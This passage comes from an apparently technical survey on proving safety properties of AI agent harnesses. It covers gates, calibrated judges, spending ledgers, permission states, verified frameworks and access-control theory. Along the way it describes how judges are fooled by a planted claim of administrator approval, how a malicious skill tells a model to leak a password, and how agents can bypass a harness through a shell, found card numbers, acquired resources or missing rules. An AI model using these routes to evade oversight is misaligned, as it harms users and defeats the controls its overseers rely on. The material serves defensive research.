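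Where exact restoration is impossible, a further action, called a compensation, may still lead to an acceptable state, as when a shop refunds a mistaken charge. Database researchers have used the idea since the 1980s for long transactions, in which each step has a matching compensating step, and *POLAR* (2026) traces its adoption for language-model agents. *Mnemosyne* (2026) rejects any compensation that would leave a valid record depending on a cancelled one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission for an action should include permission for its compensation, which meets the requirement of authority in advance. It also warns that compensation is hard when several agents act at once.

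Few agents have any of this machinery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. It is also hard to tell in advance which actions are recoverable. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They rated 62% as having no effect and 21% as irreversible. When one of them later rated 148 of the tools again with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched, and 67 of the other 73 were more pessimistic. Part of the difficulty is that a tool's name doesn't show whether its effects can be undone. In the configurations they tested, reopening a closed browser tab restored half-written text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A designer who wants a safe set of recoverable states therefore has to establish recoverability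 for the particular system, with its own backups and permissions.

### What a gate can enforce

Many useful rules don't raise the problem of unfinished work, because refusing an action never breaks them. Ray's theory is about these rules. It concerns a gate, the part of a harness that allows or blocks each proposal before it takes effect. The example throughout is an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three policies:

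- P1: never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list;
- P2: never transfer more than a fixed total to any recipient in one day;
- P3: send nothing after the user has revoked access.

Ray defines a policy as a set of acceptable histories, where a history is the sequence of actions that took effect. Blocking an action adds nothing to the history, so it can't make an acceptable history unacceptable. A good gate is sound, meaning that no sequence of proposals, however hostile, leads to an unacceptable history. It is also transparent, meaning that it never interferes with a sequence of proposals that would have been acceptable anyway. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve, since a gate that blocks everything is sound.

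Ray's first theorem states which policies a gate can enforce with both properties. The policy must be a safety property in the technical sense, meaning that every violation happens at a definite step and no later step can correct it. The gate must also be able to tell from its own memory whether the history so far is acceptable. For P3, it needs to remember only whether the user has revoked access. For P2, it keeps a running total for each recipient and day.

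One direction of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the history and blocks exactly those actions that would make it unacceptable. For the other direction, suppose a policy forbids some infinite history, even though it could still have continued acceptably after any finite number of steps. A transparent gate must allow each step, because that step might belong to an acceptable history, so it allows the whole forbidden history.

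One such unenforceable policy is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A missing confirmation may still arrive, however late, so the gate can never detect a violation. The gate has also already let the payment through and can't reverse it. The designer can instead enforce a rule such as "no second payment until someone has confirmed the first".

In the terms of an invariance certificate, the gate's memory is the state, the acceptable histories are the safe set, and the gate keeps the system inside that set whatever the model proposes. The proof assumes nothing about the model's behaviour, but it does assume that blocking has no consequences of its own, and Ray says explicitly that the theorem ignores delays and retries. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the migration, where the passage of time alone can cause the loss.

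### Whether a policy forbids anything

A company that writes policies for its agents will want to check them for mistakes before relying on them. A basic check is whether a policy ever forbids anything, since a mistake in a rule may keep it from ever applying. Ray proves that for some policy languages, no program can perform this check correctly for every policy.

The proof uses an old result about machines with two counters, which they can raise, lower and compare with zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation given suitable instructions, and no program can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever halt. If a policy language has two such counters, one can write a policy that simulates the machine step by step and forbids an action only if the machine halts. A program that could decide whether the policy ever forbids anything could then also decide whether the machine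 halts. The gate can still enforce such a policy, because at each step it only has to update the counters and check the next action.

The question becomes decidable if counters can only rise and the rules compare each one only with fixed numbers. With a cap of $100 and amounts in whole dollars, every total above 100 has the same consequences, so the checker needs to distinguish only 102 values: 0 to 100, and "more than 100". The number of recipients doesn't matter either, because if each has a separate total under the same cap, some recipient can exceed it exactly when a single imaginary recipient can. Ray shows that the question is in PSPACE for this restricted language, meaning that a computer can solve it with memory that grows at most polynomially with the input's length, though the time may grow exponentially.

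The restricted language covers spending caps, rate limits, revoked permissions and the rule that users must log in before gaining access. Small additions can take a policy outside the language. For example, letting refunds lower a running total breaks the requirement that counters only rise. Comparing two counters can also take a policy outside the language, because the difference between them can fall even when both are rising.

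### Predicates that only a judge can decide

P2 and P3 depend on facts that a program can establish with certainty, but P1 depends on whether an email contains personal data, and there is no exact test for that. For example, "The patient in room 12 is doing better" may identify the patient to some readers but not others. A harness has to rely on a judge, usually a language model, to give each proposal a risk score, and block proposals that score at or above a threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless proposals but misses more violations. Ray applies a classical result from statistics to show that the information available to the judge determines the best possible trade-off, whatever rule is used.

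The threshold can still come with a guarantee. The designer collects examples of real violations, has the judge score them, and sets the threshold at the lowest score. With 19 examples, a new violation is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 5%. With more examples, the designer can set a higher threshold and keep the same 5% limit. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples. It also requires that violations in deployment be of the same kind as the examples, so that swapping a new one for an old one would not change the odds.

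With fewer than 19 examples, no observed score is low enough to support a 5% target, so the method blocks everything. This satisfies the guarantee but is useless. For a run of 20 actions, the simplest version of the method divides the 5% among the actions and needs 399 examples. If the designer can calibrate on complete runs, 19 runs that each contain a violation are enough.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant in a document or web page. The judges saw each instruction without the surrounding events and had to spot attacks in general, not personal data. Their AUC ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. The AUC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen attacker goal a higher score than a randomly chosen user request, and guessing gives 0.5.

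At a target of 5% missed violations, all 23 thresholds blocked everything. This was due more to the small amount of data than to the quality of the judges. Ray calibrated on half of the items at a time, which left about half of the 35 violations, fewer than the 19 needed for a 5% target. At a 10% target, Google's small open model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations and blocked 78% of the legitimate requests. On an easier set of 60 tool calls, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and an AUC of 0.98 met the same target while blocking only 3% of the legitimate calls. The share of legitimate requests blocked to meet a target therefore depends heavily on which violations the judge has to recognise.

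An attacker can also undermine the guarantee by making violations look different from the examples. When Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the judges' input, the share of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. Gemma's rose from 23% to 80%. If such tricks can raise the miss rate by at most η per action, a guarantee of δ over H actions weakens to δ + H × η. With δ = 5%, H = 20 and η = 1%, that is 25%. Nobody has proven an upper limit on η for rewordings in general, because testing particular phrases gives only a lower bound. This attack doesn't change the gate's decisions on P2 and P3, because they don't use the judge's score.

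### Refusals and the next proposal

Testing a judge on a fixed list of actions doesn't show how an agent reacts to a refusal. The agent may give up, ask the user for help, or try the same thing with another tool. Ray therefore also ran a complete agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, through 949 AgentDojo episodes in each of three conditions.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
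|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 of 949 (0.4%) | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, higher threshold | 12% | 30 of 949 (3.2%) | 24.3% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks, but mainly by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the 560 episodes about office work, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The stricter gate still blocked 85% of calls there, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

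Ray then reran the 389 episodes from the other three areas and compared the results episode by episode. In 34 episodes an attack succeeded only without the strict gate, and in 5 only with it. With the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one action sometimes diverts the agent into a different attack. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because results varied between runs even without a gate. Attacks on the ungated agent succeeded in 45 of these episodes the first time and 38 the second.

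The theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiment. Suppose two agents each make a first proposal that is a violation with probability 10%, and the judge can't identify violations. If a gate allows the first proposal, both agents follow it with something harmless. If a gate blocks it, the first agent stops, while the second makes another proposal, which is a violation half of the time. To prevent every violation, a gate must block both agents' first proposals and the second agent's next one. The expected number of harmless proposals it blocks is 0.9 for the first agent and 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 for the second. Without a gate, the two agents produce identical logs, so no amount of ungated log data is enough to determine which figure applies.

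The same holds for safety. A gate that blocks only the first proposal is always safe with the first agent but lets a violation through half the time with the second. To learn how agents react to refusals, we need runs in which something refuses them. Cartagena and Teixeira compared runs with and without blocking and found that models attempted forbidden calls equally often in both. But they recorded only whether a run contained any forbidden attempt, and a model had no sign of the blocking until the harness denied a call. By then it had usually made the attempt that counted, so the result is weak evidence of what models do after a refusal.

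Ray shows how to use belief states to compute the best gate for any acceptable level of risk, given a finite model of how the agent responds. The gate's memory can greatly affect how many harmless proposals it blocks. In a two-step example, the second proposal gets the same score whatever came before, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the gate has just blocked a high-scoring proposal and 2% of the time if it has just blocked a low-scoring one. To keep the risk at 5%, a gate that stores the first score blocks 0.55 harmless proposals per run on average. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14. Ray chose the probabilities in this example. The corresponding probabilities for the agent in the AgentDojo runs are unknown, so the best gate for that agent is unknown too.

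## Spending limits and permissions as the certified state

A designer can prove some things about an agent without predicting how it will react to a refusal, by certifying only the harness's own records and letting the model propose any action. Spending limits suit this approach because the harness can count money exactly and refusing a payment never causes an overspend. Suppose an agent orders supplies for a small office and may spend at most $500 in total. The failure set contains every state in which it has spent more than $500.

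### A 500-dollar ledger

The harness keeps two numbers. One is the money spent, meaning the charges that have gone through. The other is the money committed, meaning the most that payments already approved could still cost. The barrier function is

h = 500 − spent − committed,

and the safe set contains the states in which h is at least 0. The harness can change the ledger in only three ways:

- It approves a payment of up to q dollars only if q is positive and h − q ≥ 0, and then adds q to the money committed.
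- When a payment settles for a dollars, where a ≤ q, it subtracts q from the money committed and adds a to the money spent. This raises h by q − a.
- When the payment provider confirms that it will never charge for an approved payment, the harness subtracts q from the money committed.

Since h starts at 500 and none of these steps takes it below 0, it stays at 0 or above after any number of steps. The money committed is never negative, so the agent never spends more than $500. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if the model is confused, hijacked or trying to overspend.

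Unlike the barrier functions described earlier, h is positive in safe states and falls with each payment. However, a function that equals 0 where h ≥ 0 and 1 elsewhere meets all three of the original conditions.

Committed money is easy to forget because it hasn't left the account yet. If the model proposes three payments of $200 before any of them settles, the account balance still includes that $600.

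| Proposal | Spent | Committed so far | Check of 500 − spent | Check of 500 − spent − committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $200 | $0 | $0 | $500 left: approve | $500 left: approve |
| Second $200 | $0 | $200 | $500 left: approve | $300 left: approve |
| Third $200 | $0 | $400 | $500 left: approve | $100 left: refuse |

A harness that checks only 500 − spent approves all three, and the agent has spent $600 once they settle. The money spent therefore fails the sufficiency test, and after the third approval no refusal can prevent the overspend. Delays between approval and settlement are normal. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes systems in which authorisation, payment, settlement and delivery happen at different times and involve different parties, and finds that individually valid steps can together produce an inconsistent outcome.

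Even the right formula fails if two parts of an agent can use the ledger at once. With $300 left, two requests for $200 may both pass the check before either has recorded its commitment. Khan's *Token Budgets* (2026) reproduced this race condition with agents that delegate work in parallel. The version without a lock overspent in all 30 runs. Three versions that prevented the race, including a simple counter with a lock, never overspent in 30 runs each. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of budget overruns from 21 agent projects, including one overrun that cost a user about $2,150. Khan found these reports by searching for such failures, so they don't show how common overruns are.

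### From the ledger to the bank account

The induction proves a fact about two numbers in the harness. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) works out what it takes to prove the same about real charges. In its system, an agent must attach a formal proof to each tool call, and a small program checks the proof before the call runs. For a payment, the proof is one line of arithmetic showing that the money reserved so far plus the new limit does not exceed the budget. The order in which the steps happen connects this arithmetic to the bank account.

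The harness first writes a ledger entry with an identifier, a payee and a limit. Only then does it ask the provider to issue a payment instruction, such as a single-use virtual card, with the same limit. For every payment, this gives

amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ amount reserved.

The total charged across all payments is at most the total reserved, which the harness keeps within the budget. If the harness crashes after recording a reservation but before issuing the card, the ledger contains an entry without a card, which wastes part of the budget but is safe. If the harness issued the card first, a crash could leave a working card that the ledger doesn't list.

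The argument relies on two conditions. First, only the harness can request payment instructions, and it never deletes or lowers an entry. Second, the provider accepts no charge without an instruction and keeps the total charged under each instruction, including fees and repeated attempts, within that instruction's limit. A designer can verify the first condition in the harness's code, but the second depends on another company's behaviour. If the provider tolerates a small excess, the harness must reserve the limit plus that tolerance. The guarantee outlasts the session, because the existing reservations cover any late charges as long as nobody can issue new cards afterwards.

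If ledger entries are never lowered, a $150 charge to a $200 card takes the full $200 out of the budget. The office ledger returns the unspent $50, which is safe only if the provider can no longer charge the card. A similar choice arises when a connection fails and leaves it unclear whether an operation went through. *Agent libOS* releases a reservation if it is certain that the operation never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the whole reservation as used.

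Sometimes the maximum cost isn't known in advance. An agent's own model calls also cost money, and Khan's software reserves the estimated amount before each one. The default estimates were typically several times the actual cost. For reasoning models, even these estimates aren't a reliable maximum, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on output length doesn't cover.

### Subscriptions, credit and sub-agents

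A subscription takes money without the model proposing anything, so refusing proposals doesn't stop it. The harness itself must be able to cancel the subscription, and must do so early enough. Suppose a service charges $40 a month, and cancelling stops every charge except the next one. Before each charge, the harness must either commit $40 for the charge after it or cancel. If the agent buys nothing else, the budget covers twelve charges, or $480. The harness has to cancel before the twelfth, because it couldn't cover a thirteenth. If it can't rely on cancelling, no finite commitment is enough, and it should refuse the subscription or pay with a card that has a fixed total limit.

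Ciliberto and colleagues apply similar reasoning to computing jobs that add to a bill until they are stopped. Let b be the bill so far, r the most the jobs can charge per hour, and d the number of hours it takes to stop them. With a budget of $500, the safe set requires b + r × d ≤ 500, which always leaves enough money to shut down. To wait p hours before its next check, the harness needs b + r × (p + d) ≤ 500. If the jobs cost $10 an hour and take two hours to stop, a harness that checks hourly can wait for the next check only if the bill is at most $470. The migration had the same structure, with room in the queue in place of money.

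Credit creates a commitment on the day of the purchase, even if the first bill arrives months later. If the agent buys a $300 desk on credit at 2% interest a month, to be repaid in full after three months, the harness must commit $318.36. Borrowed cash is more dangerous, because a poorly designed ledger may count it as negative spending. The agent could then borrow $300, spend $800 and still appear to be within its $500 limit. The ledger should record the repayment as a commitment and not add the loan to the allowance. The harness has to refuse deals with no maximum loss, such as selling borrowed shares, because no commitment can cover the worst case.

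An agent can also pass part of its budget to sub-agents. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegating authority between agents, puts a spending ceiling in each token that one agent gives another, but other software must add up the agents' spending. Three sub-agents with ceilings of $200 could each stay within their limit and together spend $600. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, prevents this by subtracting a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent with $500 could give a sub-agent −$100 and end up with $600. The next version fixed this. The office ledger requires q to be positive for the same reason.

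### Permissions that can only shrink

A list of permissions can also serve as the certified state. Let P₀ be the permissions the agent starts with, such as reading the stock list and emailing suppliers, and let B be the number of permissions it holds that are not in P₀. B starts at 0. If the harness can remove permissions but has no operation that adds one, B stays at 0, so the agent never gains a permission outside P₀, such as deleting customer records. If the agent needs a new permission, a person has to grant it, and the proof starts again from a new P₀.

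The difficulty is that an agent can gain new abilities by using the permissions it already has, while the list stays the same. It may rent a server, open an account or start another agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give three cases that a spending limit and a check on the original request would both miss:

- A task allows the agent to spend $20 on one server that can only read data. The order, payment and delivery are all correct, but the server comes with an administrator's key and access to outside networks.
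- A task allows one active worker, and the agent enrols four free ones under different names. The ledger doesn't change, because they cost nothing.
- The agent gets a refund for a purchase. The money returns to the budget, but the key that came with the purchase still works.

In Zhu and Wang's design, an agent can't use a resource it receives until the harness approves it. The harness first locks the resource away, then reads from the provider's records what the resource can do and works out what the agent would control with it added to its existing resources. If the whole collection is within the limits, the agent gets a handle for asking the harness to use the resource, but never the key itself. Limits on the whole collection can express rules that a list of allowed items can't, such as letting an agent read sensitive data or publish to the outside, but not both. Under a given version of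 the policy, all grants from the same issuer to the same controlling party count towards one total, so an agent can't reset a limit by obtaining a new grant.

Zhu and Wang use eleven assumptions to prove eight safety properties, including that splitting an acquisition or refunding it gives the agent no extra authority. In a test with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, both permitted sequences completed and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised start. The assumptions are hard to meet in a real deployment, because the harness must detect every acquisition, identify when two accounts belong to the same party, and either determine what a resource can do or assume the worst. They also restrict their proofs to registered kinds of resource, because the general question of how permissions can spread is undecidable.

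### A machine-checked harness

A proof about a ledger or a permission list is useful only if the harness's code follows the rules. Moon and Varshney (2026) address this in *Containment Verification* by formally verifying PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents. To their knowledge, this is the first formal verification of an agent framework. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

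The verified part of PocketFlow receives typed actions, which are requests in a fixed format. There are four types, including a request to read the file at a given path. The proof represents the language model as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of these types at any step. The proof therefore covers every sequence of these actions that the model could produce, whatever its training or intentions.

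Moon and Varshney compare two descriptions of the harness. The specification is a simple state machine that expresses the policy, and the implementation model is a more detailed one that follows the code. In both, an action leads to a new state and produces an event, which is what the harness does in response. If the harness rejects the action, the event has no effect on the outside. Their theorem needs four facts:

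1. The specification obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
2. The starting states of the two descriptions correspond.
3. From corresponding states, each step that the implementation model can take corresponds to some step of the specification on the same action. The two events correspond, and so do the resulting states.
4. If a step of the specification obeys the policy, the corresponding step of the implementation model does too.

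By induction, every run of the implementation model corresponds, step by step, to a run of the specification. The specification's run obeys the policy, so the implementation model's run does too. Computer scientists call this kind of argument "refinement".

For PocketFlow, the policy yields three invariants:

- every file that the agent has read is inside its workspace folder;
- every tool that it has called is on a list of allowed tools;
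- the number of steps never exceeds a fixed maximum.

The $500 cap would fit the same theorem, since it depends only on the amount of a payment and the state of the ledger.

Such proofs are slow to write by hand, so Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specification, the implementation model and the proof. They tried this on one workflow that reads files and another that retrieves documents. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow.

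Moon and Varshney took precautions against specifications that pass a proof checker because they require nothing. In the standard mode, the model that wrote the safety property couldn't see the code, so it couldn't just describe what the code already did. Each proof also had to be valid Dafny, and two deliberately damaged versions of it had to fail, one with most of the invariant removed and one with a planted modelling error.

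In a comparison where the model could see the code, one specification passed all three tests without restricting which documents the workflow could read. The workflow may read only documents on an approved list, but the specification template had no field for documents, only for file paths, tool calls and steps. The model found nothing in the code that matched the tool-call field, so it left the field empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the allowed list" was then true because there were no recorded tool calls, and no other rule covered the documents. In the standard mode, the model had recorded documents in the tool-call field, so the rule did restrict them. The equivalent mistake in the office would be to prove that a list of payments adds up to at most $500 when the harness never writes to the list. Moon and Varshney recommend also testing that each field a rule depends on can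 be non-empty.

The guarantee still depends on parts that nobody has proved correct, including the policy, the correspondence between the two descriptions, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the small piece of code that turns the language model's output into typed actions. The implementation model also leaves out concurrency, so a proof of this kind would not rule out the race that Khan reproduced.

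### Effect exclusivity

The proof covers only actions that pass through the effect boundary, the interface it describes. Moon and Varshney can draw conclusions about the outside world only if they also assume effect exclusivity, meaning that the agent has no other way to act.

The guarantee is of little use if this interface allows a general shell command, which lets the agent run any program on the machine. The agent could use the shell to read a saved card number and pay a shop directly, to edit the ledger, or to start a second agent outside the harness. The theorem remains true, but the only event it covers is "the agent called the shell", which the policy allows. Inspecting the command first doesn't solve the problem, because the command may download and run another program, and no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. Moon and Varshney write that a shell "collapses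 the guarantee onto the primitive", and they recommend narrow actions instead, such as "pay this supplier up to this amount".

Ciliberto and colleagues examine what happens to the proof when an agent can bypass the harness. Suppose the ledger shows $300 spent and the agent pays another $400 with a card number it has found. If the ledger doesn't change, it no longer matches the account, and the harness may go on approving payments. Treating direct payments as a disturbance in the proof wouldn't help, because any amount might then leave the account during any step, and the harness couldn't prove that any payment, or even doing nothing, was safe.

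Their solution is to run the agent in a sandbox with no access to the harness's files or payment credentials, and no network connection except, if the contract allows it, to the company that runs the model. The agent could then have a shell without being able to pay anyone directly, but the spending limit would depend on the sandbox as well as the ledger. Designers usually test sandboxes rather than prove them correct, and Moon and Varshney mention a Linux kernel flaw that gave ordinary programs administrator rights and went undiscovered for nearly a decade.

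### Three other designs

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far reviewing an agent's tools once, before installation, can replace the greater work of checking every call. Its example is a skill, a reusable package of code and written instructions, that sends email. The code sends whatever text the model supplies. A safe version instructs the model to use a fixed template, while a malicious version with the same code and interface instructs it to copy a password into the message. If a review gives the same verdict on a safe version and a leaking one, a gate that must never permit a leak has to keep checking both while they run. The theorem doesn't apply to a review that can tell the two apart, but a review of written instructions would have to recognise every harmful rewording.

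PACE checks each call just before it runs. It traces whether secrets or untrusted text could have influenced the call, and tests the call's effects against nine requirements, including the budget and the limits on delegation. The permissions come only from the user's authenticated request, so nothing the model writes can extend them.

The full guarantee applies to a strict version of PACE, but all the experiments used a more permissive one. The permissive version can restore a call that one of its checks has blocked, and can release a call that fails the budget check if the designer has labelled its effects as reversible, internal and temporary. A payment shouldn't have that label, so the spending cap depends on the designer labelling payments correctly. The permissive version had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. This is good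 evidence that it resists those attacks, but the comparisons didn't test a spending cap. Li and colleagues specify reservations that would survive a crash, but did not include them in the software they tested.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the office ledger. The state consists of the total transferred so far, the daily limit and the agent's privilege level, which start at 0, 500 and 1. The total may not exceed the limit, and the limit may differ from 500 only if the privilege level is at least 10. Before each action, a program called a solver tests whether the resulting state is consistent with both rules. If an agent splits a large transfer into small ones, the guardrail stops the first one that would take the total above 500. If the agent tries to raise the limit, it fails the second rule because its privilege level is below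 10.

In tests with five models acting as the agent, the solver's decisions were always correct and took 0.44 milliseconds on average. A checker that looked at each action separately was right only half the time for four of the models, because it didn't keep a running total. The solver's perfect score was expected, because the attacks violated the same rules it enforced. The state has no separate entry for money committed, so the harness must add each transfer to the total when the transfer is sent, not when it settles. The argument also assumes that no transfer is negative.

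The solver checks whether an action *can* be consistent with the rules, which is enough only if the action has a single known result. Suppose the agent has transferred $480 and proposes another $10, with a fee between $0 and $20. The transfer is consistent with the limit if the fee is $0, so the solver would approve it, although the total could reach $510. A safe check would look for a possible fee that breaks the limit and approve the transfer only if there is none. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every action has a single result known in advance to the solver.

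*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives each action a condition that must hold before it and another that must hold after. The certificate for a whole run also requires each step to start in the state where the previous one ended. The conditions can cover data leaks, budgets, forbidden tools and destinations, consistency with the state of the task, and the completeness of the log. To test the checks, Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe proposals into runs of an agent that managed files. The harness running the checks blocked 12, while a filter that looked for forbidden patterns blocked 5. Of the six that passed the harness, one moved a recently modified file, which no rule prohibited. The other five were deletions in a task whose budget allowed five, and the harness blocked the sixth deletion.

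### Harm within the limits

Koomullil had counted those five deletions as unsafe, but they broke no rule. A limit on the number of deletions doesn't distinguish five temporary files from the only copies of five contracts. The $500 cap has the same weakness, since it limits only what leaves the account. The agent could email every supplier that the office is closing, which costs nothing. It could sell a $2,000 printer for $1, which brings money in. It could spend $15 on a web address that resembles a bank's and use it to collect passwords.

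Ciliberto and colleagues treat this as a separate condition, called adequacy. Whenever the records satisfy the rules, the situation the records describe must be one that the people involved would accept. In their main example, a travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The booking is within budget, but the contract also requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and the hotel has a 5. If the hotel were rated 8, the agent could book it for the commission even if a better one were available at the same price.

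Adding rules can prevent more kinds of harm, but only those that the designer has thought of and the harness can check for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can follow every existing rule and still exploit a missing one. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their guarantee because these depend on what a message means. The office also cannot prevent the false email by lowering the spending cap, because sending it costs nothing.

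## What access-control theory proves about permission states

A harness that can only remove permissions is easy to certify, but people who work together have to share files and give one another access. Since the 1970s, computer-security researchers have tried to prove properties of systems in which permissions can spread. They had multi-user computers in mind, but their results apply equally to an agent that can receive access or pass it on.

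### Bell and LaPadula's theorem

A military computer may hold both secret and unclassified files. Bell and LaPadula modelled such a computer as a system with states and transitions in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). A later version of their model became the main basis for the US government's evaluation of trusted computers, according to McLean's *The specification and modeling of computer security* (1990).

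In the model, a subject is a user or a running program, and an object is usually a file. The state records which subjects are currently reading or writing which objects, and the security level of each subject and object. It also contains an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object, in which each cell lists what that subject may do with that object. A state counts as secure if the matrix permits every current access and the accesses obey two rules about levels:

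- No reading up: a subject may read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's.
- No writing down: a subject that is reading one object may write to another only if the second object's level is at least as high as the first's.

The second rule protects against malicious programs. If a general unknowingly runs one, it may be able to read secret files, but it can't copy them into a file that anyone can open.

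Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem shows by induction that every later state is secure if the starting state is secure and every transition meets two conditions. Each transition must add no access that breaks a rule under the new security levels, and must end any existing access that the new levels make illegal. To express this as a barrier function, let B be the number of current accesses that break a rule. B starts at 0, and no transition that meets the conditions can leave it above 0.

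This proof works for almost any definition of a secure state. McLean made this point in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985) by reversing the second rule, so that subjects could copy secrets into unclassified files, such as the text of the Washington Post. The same argument proves that this system always stays "secure", so the theorem is no evidence that Bell and LaPadula chose a good definition.

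### System Z

*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) describes System Z, a disastrously insecure system that satisfies the original definition. System Z starts in a secure state and has only one kind of transition. When any subject requests any access to any object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, adds the permission to the matrix and grants the access.

Suppose a visitor with the lowest clearance asks to read a secret war plan. After the transition, the plan and the visitor have the same level, so the visitor is not reading up. Nobody can write down either, because only one level remains in use. The matrix permits the access, so the new state is secure and the theorem applies, even though anyone can read anything on request.

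The theorem's condition applies to each access and the levels in the same state, without comparing those levels with earlier ones. It therefore protects secrets only if transitions don't change levels without good reason, an assumption security researchers call tranquility. Strong tranquility means that levels never change, while weak tranquility allows changes only when an authorized subject explicitly requests them. The office ledger relies on strong tranquility, because its $500 limit is fixed. If a harness raised the limit whenever a payment would exceed it, the barrier function would stay at 0 or above however much the agent spent.

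McLean proposed that a transition may change a security level only if it changes nothing else and every current access stays legal. System Z breaks this rule because it changes levels and grants access in one step. But McLean admitted that the rule is too weak, because a system could lower a file's level while nobody is using it and let a visitor open it later. Storing the original levels in the state would reveal the change, but only if no transition can alter the stored copy, which is also a condition on transitions.

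Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replied that System Z does meet the model's definition of security and that this is not a flaw. The definition is meant to cover only three aspects of security. A designer who doesn't want System Z's transition can exclude it by adding tranquility, which the 1973 report had included. Bell agreed that the induction doesn't justify the definition, and called the induction "just a pleasant characteristic" of some properties.

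Bell also described a computer that needs such a transition. Forward observers carry it on their backs near the front, and it must destroy its secret data if the enemy is about to capture it. It overwrites every file and then lowers them all to unclassified, which is harmless because the files no longer contain anything secret.

This example supports Bell's point that a designer may want the transition, but it also shows a limit of the model. The model records who has access to a file but not what the file contains, so it can't represent the overwriting. Two computers can have the same permission state even if one holds blank files and the other holds war plans. Lowering every level is safe on the first but exposes the war plans on the second, so the permission state fails the sufficiency test for the claim "no visitor learns a secret". To certify permissions by level, a designer must restrict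 who can change the levels, and even then the certificate doesn't establish that each file's level suits its contents.

The dispute mattered in practice because official evaluations used the definition. Good (1986), in *The Foundations of Computer Security*, argued that System Z showed the acceptance criterion was wrong, and that people would trust certified computers too much. Bell's defence of the model is fair, but a buyer may not know which aspects of security the certification covers.

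### Whether a right can leak

Bell and LaPadula set their rules in advance. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked what can be proved when designers write their own rules. In their model, the state is an access matrix, and a system is a list of rights and commands. Each command checks whether specified cells of the matrix contain specified rights and, if they do, carries out a fixed series of operations. These operations can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects.

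In their main example, anyone can create a file and becomes its owner. The owner can give other subjects the right to read, write or execute the file, but can't give away ownership. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and lets Joe execute the first and read the second:

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that didn't contain it. Before giving Joe the right to read Data, Sam may want to know whether it could spread further. Sam could spread it too, so the test leaves out Sam and everyone else Sam trusts. In this system, the right is safe with Joe because only an owner can pass on rights to a file, and no command gives an existing file a new owner. The proof uses the invariant "nobody except Sam owns Data".

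Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every access-control system, whether a user or program could ever gain a particular permission it now lacks. They did this by showing that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape.

| Turing machine | Access matrix |
|---|---|
| A cell of the tape | A subject |
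| The cell contains the symbol X | The subject has the right X over itself |
| The machine is in state q and reading this cell | The subject has the right q over itself |
| One cell is just left of another | The first subject owns the second |
| This is the last cell used so far | The subject has the right "end" over itself |

Each instruction of the machine becomes one or two commands. For example, the command for "in state q, on reading X, write Y, move left and switch to state p" runs only on a subject that has an owner and holds rights q and X over itself. It replaces X with Y, deletes q, and gives the owner right p over the owner itself. When the machine moves beyond the last cell, a command creates a new subject.

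At most one command can run at any moment, so the matrix follows the machine exactly. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will. Adding a command that gives a particular subject a new right once the final state appears extends the result to leaks to that subject. Ray's proof about policy languages used a machine with counters in the same way.

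The result doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular system safe, as with Sam and Joe, but it is hard to avoid by restricting the commands in a simple way:

- If commands can't create anything, the matrix can't grow and the question is decidable. But it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.
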